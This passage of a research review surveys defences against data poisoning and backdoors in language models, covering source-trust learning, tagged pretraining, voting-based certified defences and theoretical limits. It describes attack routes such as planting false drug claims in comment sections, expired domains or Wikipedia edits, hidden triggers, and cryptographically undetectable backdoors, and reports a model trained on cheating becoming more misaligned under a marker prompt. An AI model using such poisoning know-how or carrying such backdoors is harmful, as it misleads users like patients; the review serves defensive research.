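The researchers also tried skipping the first stage and replacing the tags with "is" and "is not". The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked for the person's name, but not when asked about facts such as the country where the person had lived. This fits the evidence that simply labelling a statement false has a shallow effect.

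### Larger models and real data

The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B, which suggests that it might be stronger in commercial models. However, it weakened as batch size increased, and pretraining uses very large batches. Overall accuracy fell too, so it is unclear how much of the weakening was specific to trust.

A related experiment used a much larger model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unattributed examples that matched one outlet's description. The researchers varied how often the examples matched TechNews's description, then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

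| How often the examples matched TechNews | How often the model repeated TechNews on new chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model strongly favoured the better source, but it only had to repeat a description. Early tests of whether it would also behave as the more reliable outlet had described were inconclusive. All the data were in one training set, so the experiment did not test whether the order of exposure matters. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains both this result and the one with tags as a kind of inference, in which the model assigns each source the level of reliability that best accounts for the rest of its training data.

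Krasheninnikov and colleagues wrote that reproducing their effect with real models' training data was an important next step. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so it is unknown whether ordinary pretraining, in which thousands of sources differ slightly in accuracy, teaches a model to learn less from the less accurate ones.

There is more evidence on how finished models treat sources named in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that 13 models ranked types of source in a consistent order of credibility, though repetition also swayed them. But models seem poor at judging how reliable a source is. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), how far models changed their answers had a correlation of 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at weighing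 sources. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor described as right 0% of the time. Both models moved towards the option the hint named, although such a hint should count against it.

These studies measured how models respond to a prompt, which may differ from what they absorb in training. But if models learn a general trust in sources from pretraining, that trust seems to depend on a source's fame at least as much as its accuracy. This would help an attacker who can get text onto a famous site.

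### Marking text from the start

A developer can mark bad text in the training data rather than leave the model to work out which text is bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) popularised this idea as "conditional training" in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They used an automatic classifier to score every sentence in a corpus of 3.3 billion tokens, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. The model learned to write both kinds of text, and the researchers started it with the "good" marker when they used it.

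In models of 124 million parameters, the average toxicity score of the output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Models leaked less personal information when marking began earlier. Their leak score was 0.0013 when the researchers marked data throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when they marked only the second half, and 0.0023 when they marked only the last tenth. When prompts were designed to provoke leaks, it took ten rounds of refining them to bring the early-marked models to the score that the late-marked models reached after one.

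The paper lists falsehoods among the things people don't want from a model, but its experiments covered only toxicity, personal information and badly formatted code. Software can recognise all three from the text itself, but not a well-written false claim about a drug, so the developer would have nothing to base the "bad" marker on.

A web address is easier to obtain. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's address in front of it and dropped the addresses near the end of training, so that the model could work without them. Models learned up to 33% faster, and prompting them with a suitable address reduced harmful output. The paper did not study how this interacts with later fine-tuning. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments on artificial languages that models trained with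 metadata became worse at inferring the kind of text from a short passage. This could be a problem for a patient's one-line question, which is short and has no address.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of tagging harmful text in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, scattering a warning tag through the harmful documents in the corpus and adding other safety material. When a trained model wrote an answer, a search procedure repeatedly discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests after safety training and then fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to erode safety training.

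| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning tags and the search procedure | About 8% |

Removing all the harmful text made the model less safe than leaving it in, which supports the view of Raza and colleagues that a model needs some exposure to what it should reject. The effect of any early vaccine must also survive later training. The improvement did survive further training on mathematics problems, but a poisoned update would be a much harder test.

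Maini and colleagues also report that tagging only during fine-tuning left a success rate of about 30%, nearly four times the rate with tagging in pretraining. This comparison probably overstates the importance of timing, because the model tagged only during fine-tuning had standard pretraining. That apparently left out the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, which had brought the rate down to 20% without any tags.

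Tagging keeps the unwanted material in the model. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), the fine-tuning data pair each hazardous question with a harmful answer after a special marker and with a refusal when the marker is absent. The developer then omits the marker in normal use. The same design would suit labelled falsehoods, since it contrasts the two cases. But *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that behaviour trained under a marking prompt can come back when that prompt is used. Qwen3-8B, trained only on examples of cheating under such a prompt, gave misaligned answers under it 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the data were cheating examples and the rest were clean examples with a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7%. Training on this contrast can teach a model to limit a behaviour to the marked case, but it can also strengthen the behaviour in that case, in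 effect creating a backdoor.

### Bad data that made later treatment easier

Early exposure might also make later immunisation work better. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus varying amounts of unlabelled text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The table compares the toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of models trained on clean data with that of models trained on a corpus containing 10% 4chan text.

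| Later treatment | Clean corpus | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, gained most from the toxic data. The researchers plausibly attribute this to the model representing toxicity more distinctly after seeing a lot of toxic text, which lets a developer suppress it with less damage to everything else. The benefit began to shrink above 10% toxic data.

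Fine-tuning, the step that immunisation uses, gained least, with a difference of under two points. This was general instruction training, so fine-tuning aimed at toxicity might have gained more. Li and colleagues also tested a version in which each pretraining document was labelled as toxic or non-toxic at the start. This cut toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on the same test but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on another, so the benefit of labels depended heavily on the prompts.

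A corpus with more falsehoods would not necessarily make falsehood easier to remove. Abusive posts resemble each other, but a false statement about a drug looks much like a true one. If the poisoning has worked, the model also represents the planted claim as true, so suppressing whatever it represents as false would leave that claim in place.

### What sign would the poison carry?

A model that learns from a vaccine corpus to discount text labelled "false" won't necessarily discount an attacker's documents, which carry no such label. The developer would also have to show it falsehoods as they appear online, with their original style and web addresses, and include reliable text elsewhere in the training data that contradicts them. The model could then learn which features go with unreliable text and discount poisoned documents that share them.

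The table applies this to the attacks discussed earlier. The last column is a judgement based on the experiments above, since nobody has tested these cases.

| Attacker | What the model would see | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda network using known sites | An address with a poor record | Some |
| Activists posting in a forum devoted to false stories | The forum's name | Some |
| Propaganda network using new sites | An unfamiliar address | Little or none |
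| Buyer of a respected site's expired domain | A respected address | None, or worse than none |
| Commenter on a news site | The news site's address | None, or worse than none |
| Vandal who edits Wikipedia just before it is copied | Wikipedia's address | None, or worse than none |

Learned trust would work best against attackers that a developer could also stop with a blocklist of sites. Its main advantage over a blocklist would be against unreviewed sites that resemble known bad ones. It could do harm if an attacker used a reputable site's address, because the model in the tag experiment followed a trusted source over the evidence. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) warns of a similar problem in models that read images as well as text, where learned trust in news brands could help someone pass off false content as credible.

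An attacker can also earn a model's trust by publishing mostly accurate text. GPT-3 followed TechNews as closely when TechNews was right 90% of the time as when it was always right. Someone could run a medical site with accurate pages on hundreds of drugs and lie about one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn that widespread conspiracy theories could make each other look reliable because they agree. An attacker could create that agreement on purpose with a network of sites that copy one another.

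More precise marking would close some of these gaps. Korbak and colleagues found that marking individual sentences or lines worked much better than marking whole documents. A developer could likewise use a page's code to mark the comment section separately from the article, before converting the page to plain text. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted would then be judged by the record of anonymous comments, not that of the host site. This wouldn't help once another writer had repeated the claim in an article. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which concerns the stored memories of AI agents, cites a proof of a similar limit: no defence based on content or its chain of sources is reliable against laundered material unless the system fixes the material's origin when it is first written, which the web does not do.

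### A warning on all the training data

A developer who cannot tell which training examples are poisoned can add the same instruction to all of them. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code, with a backdoor that made the model give harmful answers when a trigger was present. During training, they added an instruction describing an evil assistant that misbehaves only when the user's message contains an unusual token. When they removed the instruction after training, the trigger had much less effect. They did not need to know the trigger or which examples were poisoned.

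This is the most promising result on protecting a model while it trains on poison, but the developer has to guess the form of the attack, because instructions that did not mention a trigger failed. The instruction also described the data well, since half of the examples were insecure code. The same instruction would be wrong about almost every document in a web corpus with a few hundred poisoned documents among billions, and the model might learn to ignore it. For planted claims, the nearest equivalent is a general warning that a document may be false. Slocum and colleagues found that even accurate warnings of that kind barely weakened belief in plausible falsehoods.

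## Can any defence guarantee protection?

A guarantee is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of, whereas an experiment can only show that a defence worked against the attacks tried. For data poisoning, the limit is usually a number of training items, and the proof covers one answer at a time. If an answer has a certified radius of 10, the model would have given the same answer whichever 10 training items an attacker had added or removed.

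A good average score is much weaker than a guarantee. The best immunised model in Raza and colleagues' main experiment rejected 82.5% of held-out claims, but the researchers chose those claims. An attacker needs only one claim to get through and can look for it among the 17.5% that the model did not reject. A guarantee can also be worthless, because a model that rejects every claim regardless of its training data has an unlimited certified radius. To be useful, a guarantee has to come with good accuracy on clean data.

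### Two worlds with the same corpus

Suppose n documents in a corpus discuss whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, and all of them say that it is. In one world the drug is safe, and honest people wrote the documents. In another the drug is harmful, and an attacker wrote the same n documents word for word. The rest of the corpus is the same in both worlds.

Training on identical text produces identical models or, if training involves chance, the same probability of each possible model. If the trained model answers "safe" with probability p, it is right with probability p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so no training method can do better than 50% in both.

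Immunisation on other claims does not help, because the vaccine corpus would contain the same labelled falsehoods in both worlds, so the two training corpora would still be identical. Therefore no vaccine corpus, however large, can provide a general guarantee for neighbouring and remote claims.

A model that believes every thinly documented claim has no protection against an attacker, even if attacks are rare. If 99 of every 100 such claims are honest, the model will be right 99% of the time, but it will still believe the one the attacker wrote. Declining to answer would avoid repeating a false claim but would also withhold a true one, and the model would have to decline for every fact with equally thin support.

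A better objection is that the two worlds would rarely produce the same corpus. A harmful drug leaves other evidence, such as injured patients, animal studies and warnings about related drugs. This objection is right, and it shows that a defence needs some information that differs between the two worlds and that the attacker does not control. A fact-checker's label on this claim would do, if the fact-checker had independent evidence. So would a source that the attacker cannot write to, such as a regulator's database, if the developer knows to trust it. A cue in the text works only while attackers write differently from honest authors, and an attacker who learns of the cue can remove it.

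Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proved a mathematical version of this argument. They measure the difference between two possible worlds by the total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any event. In a corpus of N items, an attacker who changes an average of δN items can make data from one world indistinguishable from data from the other. Suppose one document in 10 million discusses the drug, and the two worlds differ only in what those documents say. In a corpus of a billion documents, the attacker has to change about 100.

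The theorem covers attackers who can remove documents as well as add them. An attacker who can only publish cannot delete honest warnings about a drug, but can publish an equal number of false reassurances. If a corpus contains 100 documents that call the drug harmful and 100 that call it safe, the attacker could have written either set. No method can tell which without outside information, so the number of honest documents on a subject limits how much poison any method can resist.

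### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Backdoors raise the same difficulty. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a trigger, like any legitimate clue, is a feature of the data that helps a model predict the label. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the altered dataset tended to classify other pictures as cats if someone in them wore a hat. The poisoned pictures were at least somewhat realistic and had correct labels, so it is unclear on what grounds a detector should reject them.

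Some backdoors arise without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack, and describe how existing defences' assumptions can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand out in the model's internal activity | An attacker who knows the defence makes them blend in |
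| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small change to the image | The attacker uses another form, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data | The attacker uses correctly labelled examples |
| Many clean examples support every feature the model needs | Many useful features are rare |

Khaddaj and colleagues' own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. If g(k) is the model's average output on examples with a feature after training on k such examples, the feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of one more example. One more picture of a rare dog breed has a large effect, while one more picture with grass has a small one. The assumption is reasonable, since any stronger feature would make a better trigger. They prove that the defence finds the poisoned examples when this assumption holds, and it worked against a range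 of standard attacks on images.

The method would be harder to apply to planted claims. A few accurate documents can also greatly change a model's answer about an obscure fact, so a search for strong features might flag rare truths along with the poison. The trigger in the earlier example, an invented "Larkfield guideline", may also be hard to detect. Real guidelines do change the right answer to medical questions, so the invented one may look like another real guideline in the corpus.

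Immunisation assumes that planted claims resemble labelled falsehoods in some way that true claims do not. A proof that it guarantees protection would have to define this resemblance precisely, and an attacker who read the definition could write a claim that didn't fit it.

### Limits from learning theory

Theorists were studying bad training data long before language models existed. Much of their work uses "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which a learner receives random labelled examples and must, with high probability, find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li let an adversary supply some of the examples. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows everything the learner has done so far.

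If the adversary supplies a share η of the data, no learner can reliably reach error ε once

η ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that this holds however many examples the learner has. A version of the two-worlds argument explains why. Suppose two rules disagree on a share ε of clean examples. Those examples make up (1 − η)ε of the training data. When η = (1 − η)ε, which rearranges to the formula, the adversary can match them with as many contrary examples, so the learner has equal evidence for both rules.

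For an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.99% malicious data, and an outsider could hardly write that much of the web. But by the same formula, an attacker who controls a millionth of the data can force an error rate of about a millionth. If questions about taking one particular drug during pregnancy make up a millionth of the data and of what users ask, the attacker could get all of them answered wrongly while the model's overall accuracy stayed at 99.9999%.

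Later work therefore gives the attacker a specific target. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025), the attacker sees the training sample and the test question, then changes up to a share η of the sample. The learner trains on the altered sample without knowing the question. The attacker can change the sample differently for each question, and the learner's error is the share of questions it gets wrong.

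Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, found that any class of rules learnable from clean data remains learnable, with certificates, if the share of the sample an attacker can change shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. If the attacker can always change a fixed share, the error can approach 100% for some classes.

The theorem concerns a learner designed to resist poisoning. It therefore does not contradict the finding that, under ordinary training, about 250 documents can plant a backdoor whatever the size of the corpus, even though they become a vanishing share of it as it grows. The theorem also guarantees protection only for most questions, which may not include the one an attacker cares about. Gao and colleagues also tested ordinary image classifiers and found that the more accurate methods, such as convolutional neural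 networks, were often more vulnerable. They suggest that models that memorise their data may be easier to mislead about a particular case, but two standard ways of discouraging memorisation did not help.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, worked out the best achievable error for a fixed share η. If some rule in the class fits all the clean data, that error is proportional to

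d × η,

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. Formally, it is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign every possible combination of two labels. More flexible learners are harder to protect in the worst case. Large neural networks are extremely flexible, with a VC dimension at least comparable to their number of parameters. With d at a billion and η at one in 10 million, d × η is 100. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives no protection at all.

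Real corpora also contain honest mistakes, so no rule fits them perfectly. If the best rule in the class has error OPT, Hanneke and colleagues give a method whose error is at most a constant times OPT plus a term proportional to d × η. They also show that, for any method that makes no random choices, there is a case where an attacker can raise the error to at least twice OPT.

Their certificates show that an answer is stable, not that it is true. A model that would have given the wrong answer without any poison can still have a large certified radius for that answer. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) aim to certify that the answer is correct. This requires an extra assumption connecting the data to the truth, such as that the right answers follow some rule in a known class. For isolated facts about drugs, it is hard to see what that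 class would be.

### The lethal dose

Unlike the general limits, Wang and colleagues' lethal dose conjecture distinguishes between easy and hard questions. The conjecture is that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer a question accurately, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N, ignoring constant factors. The reasoning is that above this level, a random sample large enough to learn from will usually contain some poison.

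The conjecture has been proved for several simplified tasks. The most relevant has m unrelated questions, where learning one answer reveals nothing about the others. A learner needs about m random examples before it is likely to have seen the question it will be tested on. If the training set has N examples, an attacker can defeat any defence by changing about N/m of them. That is the average number of examples per question, so the attacker only has to match the honest evidence on one question.

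Many obscure facts are partly like this, though few are completely unrelated to everything else. A model that understands how a class of drugs affects a foetus may need only a few documents to work out the risk from a new drug in that class. That lowers n and so raises the amount of poison a defence could tolerate. Immunisation could have the same effect if labelled falsehoods helped the model learn true facts from less evidence, but training on good pharmacology seems a more direct way to do this.

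### Voting among separately trained models

The best-known method with a guarantee is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed for image classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Assign each training item to one of k parts, using a fixed calculation on the item's own content.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Have all k models answer the question, and return the most common answer.
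4. Compute the certified radius from the vote.

Because the assignment depends only on the item itself, adding or removing one item changes one part and therefore at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the certified radius is

(n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down,

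with a small adjustment for ties. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. The proof needs no assumption about what the poison looks like, only that each model depends on nothing except its own part. Levine and Feizi therefore had to fix the order of the training data and all the random choices.

A developer who wants to resist 250 poisoned documents needs a margin of about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 or so separately trained models. With exactly 500, every model has to give the same answer. With 1,000 models and two possible answers, at least 750 have to agree.

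Each model also has far less training data. Splitting a corpus of 260 billion tokens 500 ways leaves each model 520 million. At the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model the whole corpus could support. Even a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would give each model only 30 billion, enough for 1.5 billion parameters. Training might take no more compute in total, but all 500 models would have to answer every question.

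Levine and Feizi's results show the trade-off. The median radius in this table is the attack size at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Task | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
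| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Hundreds of weak models, each trained on a few dozen handwritten digits, can reach a clear majority. On the harder tasks, which are still much easier than language, using more models gave smaller certificates because each model had too little data to vote reliably.

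This method does even worse against a planted claim about an obscure subject. If only 20 honest documents mention the drug, at most 20 of the 500 models train on one, and the rest have to guess or infer the answer. An attacker's 250 documents could end up in the training data of close to 200 models. The false answer might well win the vote, and could even receive a certificate.

Levine and Feizi got much better results when they assumed the attacker could only change labels. Each model could then learn from all the images without their labels, and take labels only from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy with a median radius of 392 changed labels. The improvement depends on trusting the images. Pretraining text can't be trusted in the same way, because the attacker writes the text itself.

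*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines voting by reusing each training item in several models in a controlled way, which gives larger certificates. Wang and colleagues trained on altered copies of the images, which helped each model learn from less data. This roughly doubled the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar accuracy. If their conjecture is right, no other defence can beat voting by more than a constant factor, provided the voting models use the most data-efficient learner.

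Voting also works against backdoors, which is its greatest advantage over immunisation. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee extends to inputs with a trigger, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The software can compute a certificate for any question a user asks, including one that mentions the Larkfield guideline, even if the developer does not know that the phrase is a trigger.

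### Certificates for generated text

A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, but a language model writes a sequence of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. If poisoning changes the first token, a certificate for the fifth that assumed the original first token no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker extended partition voting to language generation in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (February 2026).

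They certify two properties. Stability means that an attacker with a given budget cannot change the output at all. Validity means that the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output, but may still change the output in other ways. Validity is often more useful, since a good answer can be worded in many ways.

It is also often easier to certify that no harmful word will win than that the winning word will stay the same. Suppose 100 models vote on the next word, and three harmless words receive 40, 35 and 25 votes. The leader is only five votes ahead, so stability is guaranteed against only two changed votes. A harmful word with no votes would have to overtake all three, so an attacker would have to switch 25 models to it just to tie.

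For a longer passage, the basic method has all the models vote on each token in turn. The certificate for the passage is the smallest radius of any token in it. To certify that a model will not produce a harmful phrase, the software supplies the phrase one token at a time and checks whether an attacker could make the phrase's next token win the vote.

The developer therefore has to specify the harmful phrase beforehand. A certificate against "this drug is safe in pregnancy" does not cover "expectant mothers can take it without concern". A vaccine corpus that protects only against listed claims has a similar limitation, but a certificate is narrower because it covers only the exact wording.

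Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment was on tool use, in which a model chooses which piece of software to call. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each. They counted all other valid tool calls as harmful outputs. The median certified radius was 249, just below the maximum of 250, so for a typical request an attacker would have to alter about 0.5% of the examples to cause a different call.

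The resemblance to the 250 documents that create a backdoor is a coincidence. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data, which immunisation relies on being clean, and not the pretraining data, whose effects immunisation is supposed to repair. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so poison in its pretraining corpus could have influenced every vote at once. This shared starting point is also probably why 100 examples were enough for such broad agreement.

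The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning. A certificate can cover a wrong choice as well as a right one. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough processors would remove most of the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

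They also certified preference training, using 20 parts and three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. With basic voting, an attacker who altered one preference example could not change the first word of 86–95% of responses. With nine altered examples, this fell to 10–46%. Harmful responses were easier to rule out. On average, the certificates ruled out a specified harmful response for its first 20 to 25 tokens when one example was altered, and for 8 to 9 tokens when nine were.

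A collective certificate, which assumes the attacker has one budget to spread over 100 prompts, extended this to more than 21 tokens even against nine altered examples. But it limits only how many of the 100 prompts an attacker can affect. It therefore has the same weakness as an average, because an attacker who wants to change the answer about one drug could still succeed even if the other 99 answers stayed the same.

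Some of the certified stability came from repetition. A model that always refuses is easy to certify, and these models tended to fall into stock refusals, which made later parts of their responses more stable than earlier ones.

In a separate experiment without guarantees, Ghitu and Wicker tested voting against a practical backdoor. They poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, when a prompt ended with "What do you think?". With voting, the attack's success rate fell from as much as 48.9% to below 6%, but it is unclear how much of the drop came from the vote itself. The poison probably reached all 20 parts of the data, and a vote between equally poisoned models should not have removed it. Each of the 20 models also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so it may have learned the backdoor less well.

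### How damage grows with the amount of poison

A theory that predicted the harm from a given amount of poison could support a weaker kind of guarantee. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, proposed one in September 2026. They measure how much poison worsens a model's predictions of clean text, using perplexity, the measure of unpredictability used in the backdoor experiments:

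Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1.

Researchers pretrained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens. The poison was a trigger followed by either gibberish or French. The damage, Δ, approximately followed a power law in the poisoned share of the tokens, ε: Δ ≈ C × εᵃ. The exponent a was generally not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and during training.

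That was unexpected. If a clean model is at a smooth minimum of the error, a small amount of poison moves it by a distance proportional to ε, and the error rises with the square of that distance. The exponent should then be 2, so a hundredth as much poison should do a ten-thousandth of the damage.

Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to the importance of rare examples. Their solvable model is a form of linear regression in which a few examples carry unusually large signals. A number q describes how common these examples are, with lower values meaning more extreme examples. The learner caps the influence of each example. A lower cap limits the influence of poison but discards more useful information. With the best cap, the exponent depends on how much clean data there is for each thing the model has to learn.

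| q | Exponent, scarce data: q/(q + 2) | Exponent, ample data: 2 − 2/q | Reduction in damage from 100 times less poison, scarce → ample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 7-fold → 22-fold |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10-fold → 100-fold |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 22-fold → 1,000-fold |

When data are ample, every part of the model receives many clean examples that dilute the poison. Most parts receive no poison if data are scarce, but one poisoned example can dominate the part it reaches. For q above about 1.24, small amounts of poison are therefore relatively more harmful when data are scarce. Simulations of the regression model matched the predicted exponents.

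The scarce case resembles an obscure subject with few honest documents, which supports the view that planted claims are most dangerous on such subjects. But the mathematics applies exactly only to the simplified regression. Connecting it to language models requires further assumptions, which Halder and colleagues leave for future work to establish.

The theory also does not measure whether an attack succeeds. A well-made backdoor barely affects clean text, so Δ can be close to zero while the trigger works every time. A bound on Δ would protect the model's general quality, but a patient who asked about one drug could still get a false answer.

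### Backdoors that no test can find

Testing the finished model can't always make up for the lack of a guarantee about training, as Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They describe how a malicious trainer can produce a classifier that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, but gives the wrong answer on any input after a slight change. Making the right change requires a secret key that only the trainer and the trainer's associates have.

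The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions. A tester with unlimited computing power might find the backdoor, but no practical test would. Checking that the trainer followed the agreed procedure is not enough either, because the trainer can hide the backdoor in the random numbers used for training.

These attackers run the training and choose its random numbers, which gives them much more power than someone who can only publish web pages for somebody else to train on. The theorem therefore does not show that poisoned documents can create an undetectable backdoor. It matters more to a developer who downloads a finished model from a stranger and immunises it, because no evaluation before or after immunisation could prove that model clean. Immunisation might not remove the backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can convert any neural network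 into an equivalent one that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged, including any backdoor.

### What immunisation would need

A developer could get a guarantee for immunisation by combining it with voting. They would split the pretraining corpus into parts, pretrain a model on each, immunise every model with the same trusted vaccine corpus, and take a vote. The usual certificate would then cover the pretraining data. Immunisation would add to the protection only if it made the models agree more often on correct answers. A developer could test this with little compute by training 50 very small models, with and without immunisation, and comparing the certified radii for true answers to questions outside the vaccine corpus. With 50 models the radius could not exceed about 25, so the experiment would test the idea but would not provide useful protection.

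Every model would share the vaccine corpus, so one malicious item in it could influence all the votes. A developer could split the vaccine corpus too, but it is small. Resisting 100 malicious items would require at least about 200 parts, and each part would hold only about eight of the 1,611 false claims in Raza and colleagues' main experiment. Only one model in 200 would then train on any particular correction.

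Another approach would be to prove a guarantee about immunisation itself, for example that a model trained on a given vaccine corpus rejects every planted claim of a certain kind. Because of the two-worlds argument, the proof would have to assume some difference between planted and true claims, and the developer would need evidence that attackers cannot remove that difference. Style is a poor choice because an attacker can copy it. It would be better to rely on planted claims contradicting well-documented facts, since an attacker cannot easily change all the evidence about a whole class of drugs. But the guarantee would then not cover false claims about isolated facts, which are the easiest to plant.

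A developer who cannot prove that a defence guarantees protection can at least replace the average score with a harder test. One team would immunise a model and publish the vaccine corpus. A second team, knowing the method, would choose the false claims, write the documents and use them to poison the pretraining of a new model. The first team would then immunise that model in the same way. The teams would report the success rate of the best attack, since a real attacker would choose that one.

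## What other defences are there?

Immunisation acts on a model that has already learned the poison. Other defences keep poison out of the corpus, search the finished model for it, or check the model's answers. A developer can combine any of them with labelled falsehoods, although the benefit varies.

### Filtering and deduplication

Developers already filter web text before training to remove spam, garbled pages and bad writing. This works against crude poison. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), researchers wrote artificial text to teach a model a secret response and made no attempt to disguise the text. An off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every piece as low quality.

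Quality classifiers do not check facts, so fluent falsehoods get through. Developers typically train a classifier to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia or seems educational, and a well-written false sentence can do both. The classifier also gives the whole page a single score. Graf and colleagues put a comment claiming that "gravity does not exist in Australia" into a stored page, and the page still scored about 300 times the minimum needed to be kept. Raising the minimum would remove more badly written pages, whether or not they were true.

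Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, did not affect whether the planted comments survived. The software compared whole documents, so it counted the same comment under 250 different articles as 250 different documents. Deduplication should work better against the Pravda network, since most of the network's articles are copies, but it would normally leave one copy of each.

A developer could use a vaccine corpus to make filtering more specific, by searching the pretraining corpus for passages that assert any of the labelled claims and then deleting them or attaching the correction. This would catch only listed claims, and the search software would have to distinguish pages that spread a rumour from pages that debunk it. Immunisation could then counter any false passages the search missed.

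### Checking who changed a page, and when

Graf and colleagues suggest using information about where text came from. A developer could remove comments before converting pages to plain text, or filter them separately from the article. The developer could give less weight to pages where strangers can post without an account, and could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat new comments as riskier. The same comparison might reveal a respected site whose content changed completely after somebody bought its expired domain.

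The researchers did not test any of these measures. Removing all comments would be simple but would also remove honest discussion, such as patients describing a drug's side effects. None of the measures would help much against an attacker who publishes false claims on a new site, because such a site has no earlier copy and no outside contributor.

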